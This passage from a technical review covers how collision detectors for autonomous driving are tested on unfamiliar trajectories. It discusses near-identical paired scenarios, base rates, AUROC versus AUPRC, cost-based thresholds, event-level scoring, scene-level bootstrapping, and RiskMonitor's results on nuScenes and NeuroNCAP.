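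Comparing the pairs can show causes of failure that an average would hide. PlanT 2.0, a policy that receives the exact position of every object, scored 100 at standard construction sites and 0 after the team removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. The site still blocked the lane, so the policy must have been reacting to the cones. Among the four strongest policies, a combined measure of success and driving quality fell by 7.2% on average when the vehicle only had to slow or stop for the unfamiliar object, and by about 34% when it had to steer around the object.

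The largest fall, 53.6%, came in scenarios that required new behaviour, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road. This benchmark pairs the blocked road with a familiar open road, so the fall reflects both the difficulty of the added hazard and its unfamiliarity, and we cannot separate the two using these pairs. Gerstenecker and colleagues checked that the task was possible by testing a rule-based driver with full information about the scene. It succeeded on 95.3% of the shifted routes, compared with 97.0% of the familiar ones.

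The 22.8% does not transfer to detectors either, because driving policies can fail without colliding and can collide for reasons other than failing to see danger. The same pairing can still be used to test detectors. A tester can take a simulated collision in which a car cuts in, replace the car with a lorry, and confirm that the collision still happens. If the detector flags only the original, the vehicle type must be the reason. The equivalent of the rule-based driver is a check that the detector's inputs contain enough information to tell whether a collision will happen, which they would not on the icy road described earlier.

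### One error in 520 paths

In *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*, Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024) tested a collision detector that predicts whether a neighbouring car's lane change will end in a collision with the ego vehicle. Its input is two seconds of relative positions, speeds and accelerations, ending one second before the possible impact.

To produce training data, the team used an algorithm that searches for pairs of very similar simulated paths, one that collides with the ego vehicle and one that does not. This pairing excludes crashes in which a car simply rams the ego vehicle at high speed, which would teach the detector little about the boundary between safe and unsafe lane changes.

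The team trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on these pairs alone. It misclassified one of 520 ordinary lane changes of a kind it had not trained on. All 520 were collision-free, so the test measured the false alarm rate, 0.19%, but could not measure missed collisions. The paths were also fairly easy to classify because they came from the random sampling at the start of the search, before it had moved towards collisions.

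A less prominent test in the same paper is more informative. The team held out variants of the pairs that lay further from the boundary, some with collisions and some without. The classifier missed 5% of the collisions, compared with 1% when the training data included such variants. Of the paths it flagged, 99% were collisions. The paper does not give the number of collisions in this test, but the whole dataset had only 210, so the higher miss rate probably reflects ten misses or fewer. The variants also came from the same simulator and search as the training pairs, so the shift from the training data is mild.

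The test timed the end of the detector's two-second window using the known moment of the collision. Litton and colleagues acknowledge that a detector on the road would not have this information. A harder test would slide the window along the whole approach and count every alarm.

### A worked design for cut-ins

Near-identical pairs can be combined with a shift in a physical parameter. Suppose a car enters the ego vehicle's lane some distance ahead and travels more slowly. The ego vehicle keeps its speed for 1 s, then brakes at 5 m/s² until the speeds match. If the closing speed is v metres per second, the gap shrinks by v metres in the first second and by v²/10 metres during the braking. The vehicles touch if the initial gap is smaller than

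v + v²/10.

The tester simulates cut-ins with gaps between 0 and 130 m, using closing speeds of 5 to 15 m/s for training and 20 to 30 m/s for the held-out set. The detector uses only the first second, before the braking starts, to predict whether a collision will follow. The two sets differ only in closing speed. They cover the same range of gaps and use the same reaction time and braking, so the correct answer for a given gap and speed never changes.

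The detector might learn a straight-line approximation, "flag gaps below 3v − 7.5". Within the range of training speeds, this rule is exact at 5 and 15 m/s and at most 2.5 m too cautious between them. If gaps and speeds are spread evenly, it misclassifies fewer than 2% of training cases. The table shows how the rule performs at higher speeds.

| Closing speed | Gap needed to avoid contact | Gaps the straight-line rule flags |
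|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7.5 m | under 7.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | under 22.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 37.5 m | under 37.5 m |
| 20 m/s (held out) | 60 m | under 52.5 m |
| 25 m/s (held out) | 87.5 m | under 67.5 m |
| 30 m/s (held out) | 120 m | under 82.5 m |

The tester then adds pairs of variants with gaps just below and just above the true collision limit. At 25 m/s, a cut-in at 87 m ends in contact, while one at 88 m ends with the car stopping half a metre short. The straight-line rule classifies both as safe, and it misses the collision in every such pair from 20 to 30 m/s. If the gaps were evenly spread at 25 m/s, the rule would still detect 77% of the collisions.

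The pairs show where the rule goes wrong, and the spread gaps indicate how often the error would matter if all gaps were equally common. A test made only of pairs would include only low-speed collisions. The contact at 87 m happens at about 2 m/s, while the worst collision that the rule misses at this closing speed is at about 14 m/s.

The tester should count a pair as correct only if the detector flags the collision and not the near miss. A detector that flags everything then gets no pairs right, although half its individual answers are correct. If the detector should also warn about near misses, the tester can instead check whether it gives the collision a higher score.

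Several details could spoil this design:

- At 15 m/s, any contact occurs within 4 s of the cut-in, but at 30 m/s it can take almost 7 s. A four-second labelling window would mark many of the fast collisions as safe, so the simulation should run for at least 8 s at every speed.
- Closing speed can only rise if the ego vehicle drives faster or the other car drives more slowly. The held-out set should include both, or the detector may fail because of an unfamiliar road speed.
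- Both members of a pair must stay in the same set. Otherwise the detector trains on an almost exact copy of a test case with the opposite label.
- The tester needs fresh pairs at 5 to 15 m/s as well. If the detector fails on those too, it cannot make such fine distinctions at any speed, and the unfamiliar speeds are not to blame.

### How far is a variant from the training data?

In the cut-in design, distance from the training data is a difference in speed, so a variant at 25 m/s is 10 m/s above the fastest training case. Recorded traffic varies in many ways at once and needs a more general measure. The usual approach is to describe each trajectory by a list of numbers, divide each number by its typical spread so that metres and metres per second become comparable, and find the training trajectory closest to the variant. It is reasonable to call the variant far away if this distance is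 greater than the distance between 99% of training trajectories and their own nearest neighbours in the training data.

Whether a trajectory counts as unfamiliar depends on which numbers are used to compare it with others. Two cut-ins can follow the same path at 10 and 25 m/s. A measure that compares only path shape gives them a distance of zero, although one may be safe and the other may end in a crash. An approach around a bend may be far from every straight training path in shape but have the same gap and closing speed as one of them. Litton and colleagues combine location and acceleration in their measure for this reason. *SafeShift* includes the distance to the nearest cluster of typical trajectories in its danger score.

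*LongComp* uses a neural network to compress a long list of features, then groups trajectories whose compressed features are similar. This can find similarities that nobody specified, but the network may discard a small difference that determines whether two cars collide. I would not rely on a learned similarity measure alone when near-identical pairs matter.

Navarro and colleagues found that scenarios unfamiliar in one way were little or no more likely to be unfamiliar in another. They measured the overlap between each pair of held-out sets as the number of scenarios in both sets divided by the number in either. The set with unusual road layouts had a 9% overlap with each of the other two, the dangerous set and the set with heavy background traffic. Two random selections of 15% of the scenarios would have an expected overlap of roughly 8%. The dangerous and background-traffic sets overlapped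 by only 1%, well below chance.

The tester can calculate several distances for each test trajectory and plot the detector's miss rate against each one. If misses increase with closing speed but not with the distance between path shapes, the developer knows which data to collect. Poh and colleagues did something similar with places by separating scenes that a training drive had passed from scenes that none had. Without that step, a general weakness of the new training set could have explained their result.

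### How repeated use spoils the set

A held-out set gives a fair estimate the first time it is used, but using it to pick the best of several detectors inflates the winner's score. Suppose a team trains 20 detectors that would each find 80% of collisions in the long run, and tests them on 100 held-out collisions. Chance will make their measured recall vary by about 4 percentage points either way. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score around 87%. The team picks that detector and reports 87%, though the detector is no better than the others. In practice, the detectors will tend to miss the same collisions, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

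Looking at individual mistakes compromises the held-out set more, because a developer who sees that the detector misses lorries at 25 m/s will naturally add fast lorries to the training data. The detector may improve, but the held-out lorries are no longer unfamiliar, so a better score on them is weak evidence that it will handle other unfamiliar cases. Adjusting the threshold after seeing the results has a similar but smaller effect.

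*Fail2Drive* forbids training on its routes, scenario definitions or new objects. It allows models pretrained on large outside datasets, which may already contain similar objects, because tracing this would be impractical. It does not limit how often developers may run the benchmark, so a team can follow every rule and still adapt its model to the 200 routes through trial and error. If models become overfitted to the published routes, the accompanying software can generate new scenarios.

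In the cut-in design, developers can test on the unused speeds between 15 and 20 m/s as often as they like, study the mistakes, and choose a model and threshold. Someone outside the team keeps the set from 20 to 30 m/s and runs it once, after those choices are final. If the detector fails and the developers learn which cases it missed, those cases become training material. The next version then needs a new set, preferably one that differs in another way, such as the angle at which the car cuts in.

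## How are missed collisions weighed against false alarms?

A detector that flags every trajectory misses no collisions, and one that flags nothing raises no false alarms. Neither is any use, so a test has to report at least two numbers, one for each kind of error. The formulas for the usual measures are:

- recall = hits / (hits + missed collisions)
- miss rate = missed collisions / (hits + missed collisions) = 1 − recall
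- false-positive rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)
- precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Recall and the miss rate depend only on the collisions in the test set, and the false-positive rate depends only on the collision-free trajectories. Adding more collision-free trajectories of the same kind leaves all three unchanged but lowers precision, which depends on both groups.

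### Precision and the base rate

Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Collisions make up a share b of all trajectories, and the detector flags a share R of them, which gives bR. It also flags a share F of the remaining 1 − b. Precision is the correct part of everything it flags:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

The table applies this to a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, for every 10,000 trajectories.

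| Base rate | Collisions flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 250 | 94.7% |
| 8% | 720 of 800 | 460 | 61.0% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | about 500 | 1.8% |

The top row resembles a balanced benchmark such as Nexar's, and the middle row the recorded nuScenes drives under the 1 m rule. Ordinary traffic probably lies below the bottom row. At a base rate of 0.1%, the detector could flag only about one in 1,100 safe trajectories if half its alarms are to be correct.

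Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show the same effect with 20 cases in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. Their classifier has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4. Its precision is 0.6 when ten of the cases are positive and 0.33 when five are. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 0.6 both times, even though most of the alarms are false when only five cases are positive.

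A held-out variant set often has a different base rate from the training set, which can make a detector look better on unfamiliar trajectories. In the cut-in design, with gaps spread evenly up to 130 m, 15% of cases are collisions at 10 m/s and 67% at 25 m/s. If a detector had the recall and false-positive rate given above at both speeds, its precision would be 77% at 10 m/s and 97% at 25 m/s. To compare results on the training and variant sets fairly, the tester can measure R and F on each set and put them into the formula with the same b.

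### Scores that do not need a threshold

All of these ratios require a threshold. Many papers instead measure how well a detector ranks trajectories from most to least dangerous. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. To calculate average precision, the tester goes down the ranking, computes the precision at each collision, and averages the results. Average precision approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, which papers call AUPRC.

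Suppose ten trajectories include two collisions. Detector C ranks the collisions first and sixth, and detector D ranks them third and fourth. Each detector correctly orders 12 of the 16 possible pairs of a collision and a collision-free trajectory, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. C's average precision is (1/1 + 2/6) / 2 = 0.67, and D's is (1/3 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.42. But finding both collisions means accepting four false alarms from C and only two from D, so D is the better choice when no collision can be missed, despite its lower average precision.

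McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain why the measures differ. If t is the score of a randomly chosen collision, F(t) the false-positive rate with the threshold at t, and q(t) the share of all trajectories that score at least t, then

AUROC = 1 − the average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) × the average of F(t) / q(t).

Near the top of the ranking, q(t) is small, so dividing by it gives false alarms there more weight. Correcting the order of two neighbouring trajectories therefore raises AUPRC more near the top, whereas it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking.

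Researchers disagree about which measure suits rare events. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision and recall because readers of an ROC plot easily overlook how many false alarms a small false-positive rate produces. McDermott and colleagues reply that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). They searched more than 1.5 million papers for the opposite claim and found that authors who made it often cited no source, or cited work that did not argue it. They think the choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, they argue, a measure should reward corrections low in the ranking, whereas AUPRC favors corrections near the top. This advice is less useful for collision detectors on ordinary roads, where collisions are so rare that a usable threshold has to be near the top of the ranking. Changes in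 the order far below that threshold affect neither misses nor false alarms.

AUPRC can also favour groups with higher base rates. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly kept whichever random change to the ranking most improved AUPRC. The ranking improved for the 5% group and got worse for the 1% group. A team that used AUPRC to choose between detectors on a mixture of busy junctions and quiet motorways could likewise end up with one that was better at junctions but worse on motorways.

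*Resolving power* (2023) explains that if one detector has the higher ROC curve everywhere, it also has the higher AUROC and AUPRC. The two metrics can rank detectors differently only when the ROC curves cross. The paper also warns that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise in small samples with few positives. Most collision tests have such samples.

AUROC has a serious weakness because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Xiong and colleagues separated collisions with objects the planner had detected from collisions with objects it had missed. For one planner, the version of RiskMonitor that uses only the planner's internal signals had nearly the same AUROC on both, 0.827 for detected objects and 0.831 for missed ones. With the threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, it flagged 56.9% of the collisions with detected objects but only 12.5% of those with missed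 ones. Most collisions with missed objects scored higher than typical safe driving, but few scored high enough to trigger an alarm.

Precision at fixed recall is closer to how people use a detector. The tester lowers the threshold until the detector has found, say, 70% of the collisions, and then calculates the precision. The result depends on the base rate and can also depend on how the software orders tied scores. Suppose 80 of 1,000 plans are collisions. An overlap check flags 50 plans, 40 of them correctly, and gives the other 950 a score of zero. Reaching 70% recall means finding 56 collisions, so the tester needs 16 more from the tied plans. Precision is 56/66, or 85%, if the software lists the tied collisions first, and 56/976, or 6%, if it lists them last. Xiong and colleagues assume a random order, in which each extra collision takes an average of 950/40 = 23.75 flags. Precision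 is then 56 / (50 + 16 × 23.75), or 13%.

### When the scores move and the threshold does not

Ranking measures have a further limitation in tests on unfamiliar trajectories, because they do not change if every score falls by the same amount. Suppose a detector's scores, which can be any number and not just 0 to 1, are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for collision-free trajectories and 2.927 for collisions, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The developer sets the alarm threshold at 1.645, so 5% of collision-free trajectories set off an alarm. The threshold is 1.282 below the collision mean, so the detector misses 10% of collisions.

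On the variants, both means fall by 1. If the variants have less traffic, this could happen to a detector such as FutureRisk, whose score rises with the number of vehicles nearby. The table also shows what happens if both means rise by 1. The precision figures assume a base rate of 8%.

| | Familiar trajectories | Variants that score 1 lower | Variants that score 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
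| Miss rate | 10% | 39% | 1% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.4% | 26% |
| Precision | 61% | 93% | 25% |

When the scores fall, the detector misses almost four times as many collisions, but its precision improves. AUROC, average precision and precision at 90% recall stay the same because they depend only on the ranking of the scores. A tester who chose the best threshold on the variants would get 0.645, recover the original error rates, and report that the detector generalises perfectly, even though a vehicle on the road would still be using 1.645.

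*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Dividing every risk estimate from a cancer model by 100 would not change its AUROC or AUPRC, but doctors would then advise even the highest-risk patients against the operation they needed.

A monitor can look much more accurate when its threshold is chosen afterwards to fit the test data than when it is set in advance. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) tested a monitor meant to detect harmful mistakes by a trajectory predictor, rather than collisions. The team labelled 2,568 forecasts by eye and counted 3.5% as harmful mistakes. With the best threshold for these data, their monitor missed 7.9% of the mistakes and had a false-positive rate of 8.4%. With a threshold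 set in advance from theory to keep misses below 5%, it missed 13.9%. A rival method, which assumes that other drivers behave as dangerously as possible, missed 7.2% with the best threshold and 48.6% with the one set in advance. Farid and colleagues thought their own monitor's excess misses arose mainly because the theory's definition of an anomaly did not quite match that of the person labelling the forecasts.

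Suitable thresholds can also vary within one dataset. For their braking experiment in NeuroNCAP, Xiong and colleagues chose a threshold for each of five groups of test scenes, using scenes outside the group. For the version of RiskMonitor that also takes scene geometry as input, these thresholds ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Each was based on only one to four scenes, so some of the spread may be chance, but the results give little reason to expect a threshold chosen on one set of scenes to suit another.

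The tester should fix the threshold before running the held-out set, and report the miss rate and false-positive rate at that threshold alongside any ranking score, such as AUROC. Reporting both also helps the developer diagnose failures. If AUROC is high but the detector misses many collisions, it may be enough to set a new threshold using a modest number of labelled variants. If AUROC has fallen too, the detector has become worse at telling collisions from safe trajectories, and changing the threshold will not fix that.

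### Setting the threshold from costs

A threshold expresses a judgement about how much worse one error is than the other. Let p be the probability that a trajectory ends in a collision. On average, leaving it unflagged costs p times the cost of a missed collision, and flagging it costs 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. The two are equal when p is

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed collision),

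and the detector should flag every trajectory with at least that probability. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule. If a missed collision is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, so the detector should flag many trajectories that will almost certainly turn out to be safe.

Agreeing on how to weigh missed collisions against false alarms is harder than doing the arithmetic. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that helps surgeons choose between a major and a minor operation for ovarian tumours. Its usual threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. Doctors from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. A team testing a collision detector could also collect opinions on the threshold and report the errors at both ends of the range.

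Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In a well-known set of loan data, refusing a loan costs 0 if the applicant would have defaulted and 1 if the applicant would have repaid, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. Counting the risk of a hard stop only when a collision detector's alarm is false would be the equivalent mistake, because following traffic faces much the same risk when the danger is real. If a hard stop causes 2 units of harm and prevents a collision that would cause 100, braking is worthwhile once the probability of a collision reaches 2/100, or 2%. If the alarm comes so late that braking prevents only half the harm, the threshold rises to 2/50, or 4%.

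All of this assumes that the detector's score is a probability. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, recommends using the cost ratio directly only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies, and the data are representative and plentiful. A detector trained on equal numbers of collisions and safe trajectories fails this condition on the road, even if it was calibrated on its training data. Elkan gives a correction for a new base rate, which is simplest in terms of odds:

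new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

On balanced data, a score of 0.75 means the odds of a collision are 3 to 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds become 3 to 999, a probability of 0.3%. The original score would have to be at least 0.91 to reach the 1% threshold from the earlier example. This correction works only if only the base rate changes, so it would not fix the normal-score example, where the distribution of scores within each class changed.

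If the ranking is good but the scores are poor probabilities, the developer can try different thresholds on validation data and choose the one with the lowest average cost:

b × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − b) × F × cost of a false alarm.

Only the ratio of the two weighted costs matters to this choice (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010). Making collisions ten times rarer relative to safe trajectories has the same effect on the best threshold as making each miss a tenth as costly. In the normal-score example, 1.645 is the best threshold at a base rate of 8% if a miss is about 7 times as costly as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, a miss would have to be about 590 times as costly for the same threshold to be best.

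A popular alternative, Youden's index, picks the threshold with the largest difference between recall and false-positive rate. Xiong and colleagues use it, as do Farid and colleagues. The index doesn't require developers to state how much worse a missed collision is than a needless stop, but Van Calster and colleagues note that it implicitly sets the probability threshold equal to the base rate. In NeuroNCAP, where about half the samples are collisions, this means treating the two errors as about equally bad. At a base rate of 0.1%, it means treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a needless stop. I doubt that many developers who use the index intend either weighting.

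Another common measure, F1, equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It ignores the costs of errors and the number of correct rejections. Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures by whether the true probabilities would get the best expected score, and whether the measure either assessed only statistical performance or properly accounted for costs. F1 was the only measure to fail both tests.

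### The danger of braking for nothing

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm is used for. When engineers search old recordings for dangerous moments, a false alarm wastes a little of a reviewer's time, so a low threshold is sensible. When the alarm triggers emergency braking, a false alarm can cause a crash.

Suppose two cars travel at 25 m/s with a 20 m gap between them, and the front car brakes at 6 m/s² because of a false alarm. The driver behind reacts after 1 s and brakes equally hard. When the rear car starts braking, the gap has shrunk to 17 m and the rear car is 6 m/s faster. This difference stays constant while both cars brake, so the rear car hits the front one 2.8 s later at a relative speed of 6 m/s. The rear driver needed a gap of at least 25 m to avoid the collision.

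Tests made up entirely of dangerous scenes cannot measure the harm from false alarms. In the NeuroNCAP experiment, the first alarm made the car brake to a standstill and stay there until the end of the run. Xiong and colleagues report how many collisions this prevented, but acknowledge that they could not evaluate the braking under the mostly safe conditions of real driving. A detector that stopped the car too readily would not score worse in such a test. Measuring the harm from false alarms requires long stretches of ordinary driving, ideally with simulated traffic behind the car that reacts to its braking.

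### Counting alarms instead of frames

Even a correct false-positive rate is not enough to work out how often a car will brake unnecessarily. A detector that classifies the scene twice a second makes 7,200 classifications an hour. If all the driving is safe and the false-positive rate is 5%, 360 of those classifications are wrong. They could be 360 separate alarms, or 30 alarms that each last 6 seconds.

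Event-level scoring merges consecutive alarms into one event and counts false events per minute or hour of driving. Xiong and colleagues define an alarm event as an unbroken run of flagged frames. An event is false if no frame labelled as a collision occurs during the run or in the 3 s after it. Consecutive collision frames form one collision episode, which counts as detected if the detector raises an alarm at any time from 3 s before the episode starts until it ends. The main results are the share of episodes detected and the rate of false events.

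Lowering the threshold can join several alarms into one, so the count of false events may fall even as the detector flags more frames. A detector that flags every frame produces only one event per recording and detects every episode. Xiong and colleagues therefore stop lowering the threshold just before the rate of false events would first exceed the chosen limit. Testers should also report the share of driving time spent under an alarm, which exposes a detector that is almost always on.

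A flickering alarm can be counted too many times. Three flagged frames separated by single unflagged frames count as three events, although a driver might experience them as one. The tester can merge alarms that are less than, say, a second apart, as long as they fix the rule before the test and apply it to every detector.

The scoring also needs a rule for late alarms. A car approaching a stationary queue at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs almost 19 m to stop, so an alarm less than 1.25 s before contact cannot prevent the crash. Counting an episode as detected only if the alarm leaves enough time to brake would make the score more relevant to safety.

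Xiong and colleagues chose thresholds that gave all detectors the same rate of false events on the drives they also used for the results. This makes the comparison fair, but it does not show how many false alarms a threshold chosen earlier would cause on new drives. The drives also totaled only 50 minutes, far too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

### How much the result depends on the scenes

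A test set with thousands of frames may contain only a few independent situations. Suppose it has 40 frames labelled as collisions, ten from each of four scenes, and the detector flags all of them in three scenes and none in the fourth. Its recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 88% if the frames are treated as independent. But a detector that misses one frame of a scene will often miss the next, so the 40 frames are effectively four cases and the interval is too narrow.

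The remedy is to resample whole scenes, a form of bootstrapping. For their nuScenes results, Xiong and colleagues drew 150 scenes at random from the set of 150, allowing repeats, and kept all the evaluated frames of each scene drawn. They recalculated every measure and repeated the process 2,000 times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. In the four-scene example, this method gives an interval of 25% to 100%, which better reflects how little the test has established. If the detector misses nothing, a different calculation is needed, because every resample gives a recall of 100%.

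A tester comparing two detectors should calculate the difference between their scores on each resample. Some scenes are hard for both detectors, and taking the difference removes much of that shared variation. For example, with the GenAD planner, the 95% intervals for the AUROC of two versions of RiskMonitor overlapped, at 83.7–90.4% and 87.3–92.8%. The interval for the difference was 1.1 to 5.1 percentage points, so the second version was better despite the overlap.

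The unit to resample is the largest group of trajectories that share a source. For NeuroNCAP, Xiong and colleagues kept all simulated runs based on the same recorded scene together, which grouped 28,025 samples into 14 units. In the cut-in design, each near-identical pair is one unit. If a tester makes 50 variants of one recorded crash, they also form one unit, even if their speeds and angles differ widely. To compare familiar trajectories with held-out variants, the tester resamples each set separately, unless every variant has a familiar partner. In that case, each pair should stay together.

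These intervals describe uncertainty about the choice of scenes, with the detector and threshold held fixed. Retraining the same model from a different random start could change the result, so testing several trained copies is useful. For one planner, Xiong and colleagues separately scored the four models that RiskMonitor averages together. The models' AUROCs were between 88.7% and 90.1%, a much narrower range than the 85.9–94.0% interval from resampling scenes. In that experiment, more scenes would have reduced the uncertainty more than further training runs.

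## How well do trajectory-based detectors work on new data?

The best published detectors distinguish collisions from safe trajectories fairly well on new scenes from the same source as their training data. There is much less evidence of how well they work on data from other sources, because most tests either retrain the detector on the new source or change how collisions are labeled as well as the traffic.

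### An early attempt with simulated crashes

American drivers have about two collisions per million vehicle miles, so recordings of ordinary driving contain almost no examples of collisions. Wulfe, Chintakindi and colleagues (2018) therefore used simulated crashes in *Real-Time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*. They wanted to predict, from the state of motorway traffic at one moment, whether the ego vehicle would collide 10 to 20 seconds later.

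Their simulator drew positions, speeds and driver characteristics from a statistical model of motorway traffic. Few of these starting situations led to a collision, so a search procedure gradually shifted the model towards those that did. The adjusted model produced more situations in which the ego vehicle was slower than the car ahead. These could end in a collision because the ego vehicle sped up to close the gap and, if its simulated driver became distracted, kept accelerating until it hit the other car. The team simulated each situation many times and trained a neural network to predict the share of runs that ended in a collision.

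Because simulated traffic differs from real traffic, the team also tried domain adaptation. They trained a second network to tell simulated examples from real ones using the first network's internal features, and penalised the first network when the second succeeded. This pushes the first network towards features that look the same in both sources, but it may also discard features that are useful only on real roads.

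The real recordings contained no crashes, so the network had to predict a more common event, a time-to-collision below 3 s. About 5% of the samples were positive, so random guessing would give an average precision of about 0.05. Every version of the network beat that, but Wulfe and colleagues call the performance quite poor. Simulated data helped when the training set had few real positives, but when it had more, the network trained only on real data did best.

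All the real data came from three 15-minute periods on one stretch of highway. The team trained on the first and third periods and tested on the second, so the test used the same road as training. The experiment shows that simulation can supplement scarce real data, but it did not test whether a detector trained in simulation finds real collisions.

### How RiskMonitor works

Crashes are scarce in driving data, so RiskMonitor evaluates planned trajectories instead. Under the 1 m rule, about one in 13 plans on the nuScenes recordings counts as a collision, so a few hours of driving provide plenty of examples.

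The detector attaches to an end-to-end planner, a network that turns camera images into a path for the vehicle, without changing the planner. Just before producing its outputs, the planner represents its own plan as a list of 256 or 512 numbers, called a token, and each road user as a similar token. The simpler version of the detector, RiskMonitor-T, reads only these tokens. It uses the plan's token to weight each road user's token, combines the weighted tokens, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1.

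RiskMonitor-T has to infer how far each road user will be from the ego vehicle, because the planner's tokens serve other purposes and don't give this distance explicitly. RiskMonitor-G uses the distances directly. The planner predicts six possible paths for each road user, and RiskMonitor-G calculates how far each path lies from the ego vehicle's planned position at six moments up to 3 s ahead. Its input for each road user is 119 numbers, which cover this relative geometry, the probability of each path, and the road user's size, heading and type.

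RiskMonitor-G also gives each road user a separate danger score, adds the highest to the overall score, then converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Xiong and colleagues chose the highest because a collision can involve just one other road user. A second, equally dangerous vehicle would therefore raise FutureRisk's score but not this part of RiskMonitor-G's. That could make RiskMonitor-G less sensitive to unusually dense traffic, but nobody has tested this.

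Safe plans outnumber collisions by about 12 to 1. To keep safe plans from dominating the training, the team divided them into four groups and trained four models, each on one group and all the collisions. This gave each model about three safe plans for every collision. The final score is the average of the four models' scores. The team also used focal loss, which gives less weight during training to examples a model already classifies confidently.

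### New scenes from the same recordings

Xiong and colleagues trained RiskMonitor on 700 nuScenes scenes and tested it on 150 others. The table shows RiskMonitor-G's results for four planners. The last column gives the precision of the overlap check on predicted positions at the same recall.

| Planner | AUROC | Average precision | Precision at 50% recall | Overlap check, precision at 50% recall |
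|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.903 | 0.618 | 63% | 58% |
| VAD | 0.907 | 0.510 | 47% | 28% |
| GenAD | 0.903 | 0.560 | 59% | 66% |
| SparseDrive | 0.908 | 0.546 | 54% | 73% |

The learned detector RiskMonitor-G ranks collisions about equally well for all four planners. At 50% recall, the simple overlap check is as good or better for two of them, though none of the differences in its favour is statistically significant. RiskMonitor-G is more useful for the remaining collisions, which the overlap check cannot rank. At 70% recall, RiskMonitor-G's precision is 37–43%, compared with 11–19% for the overlap check.

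The results look weaker when measured by collision episode instead of by single moment. With a threshold that allowed one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G detected 34–54% of episodes, depending on the planner. With a threshold that allowed one every 30 s, it detected 71–84%. These episodes, which occurred every 26–45 s, are conflicts between a plan and recorded traffic, and a real vehicle would replan before many of them led to contact. Even so, a driver would hardly tolerate either rate of false alarms.

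The UniAD results also leave out 1,369 of the 6,019 test moments, because the planner was not tracking any vehicle and RiskMonitor had no input. The table does not count an upcoming collision at one of those moments as a miss. In the later braking test, RiskMonitor raised no alarm at such moments. The detector therefore stops working whenever the planner loses track of every vehicle around it.

The 150 test scenes are new recordings, but they use the same sensors and labelling rule as the training scenes, and most nuScenes test samples lie within a few metres of a training sample. Results on these scenes therefore give little evidence of how well a detector would work in a new city or with a new camera.

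### Staged dangers in a simulator

NeuroNCAP, the second test, is further from ordinary driving. It reconstructs nuScenes scenes as three-dimensional models, adds a vehicle on a dangerous course, and generates new camera images as the ego vehicle moves. The added vehicle may be stopped in the lane, approach head-on, or come from the side. The UniAD planner had trained only on nuScenes, so these scenarios differed from its training data.

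Xiong and colleagues retrained RiskMonitor on data from the NeuroNCAP simulator before testing it there, so this test, like the one on nuScenes, held out scenes but not a whole domain. They divided the 14 underlying scenes into five groups, trained on three, used one to decide when to stop training, and tested on the last. They did this five times, so that every scene was used to test a detector that had not trained on it. Each detector had still trained on the same kinds of staged danger in the same simulator. They did not report how a detector trained only on nuScenes would perform in NeuroNCAP.

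In NeuroNCAP, RiskMonitor-G reached an AUROC of 0.872 (95% interval 0.808 to 0.929) and an average precision of 0.885. At 50% recall, its precision was 95%, compared with 63% for the same planner on nuScenes. Almost all of this gap comes from the base rate, which is 50.4% in NeuroNCAP and 8.1% on nuScenes. The precision formula in the previous section implies similar false-positive rates, 2.7% in NeuroNCAP and 2.6% on nuScenes. With the nuScenes base rate, precision in NeuroNCAP would fall to 62%.

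When the team chose a braking threshold for each group of validation scenes, RiskMonitor-G's recall ranged from 44% to 97% across the groups. The lowest figure came from a group with a single scene, so an average over 14 scenes is a poor guide to performance on a new one.

### Braking on an alarm

Xiong and colleagues then made the ego vehicle brake to a stop at the first alarm. They ran 20 combinations of scene and danger 50 times each. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

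| Staged danger | No monitor | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G | Overlap check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 36.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Head-on approach | 85.2 | 43.6 | 55.6 | 81.6 |
| Approach from the side | 70.0 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| Average | 63.9 | 26.5 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

The average collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7% with RiskMonitor-G. The overlap check did almost as well for stationary vehicles and approaches from the side, so most of the learned detector's advantage over it came from head-on approaches.

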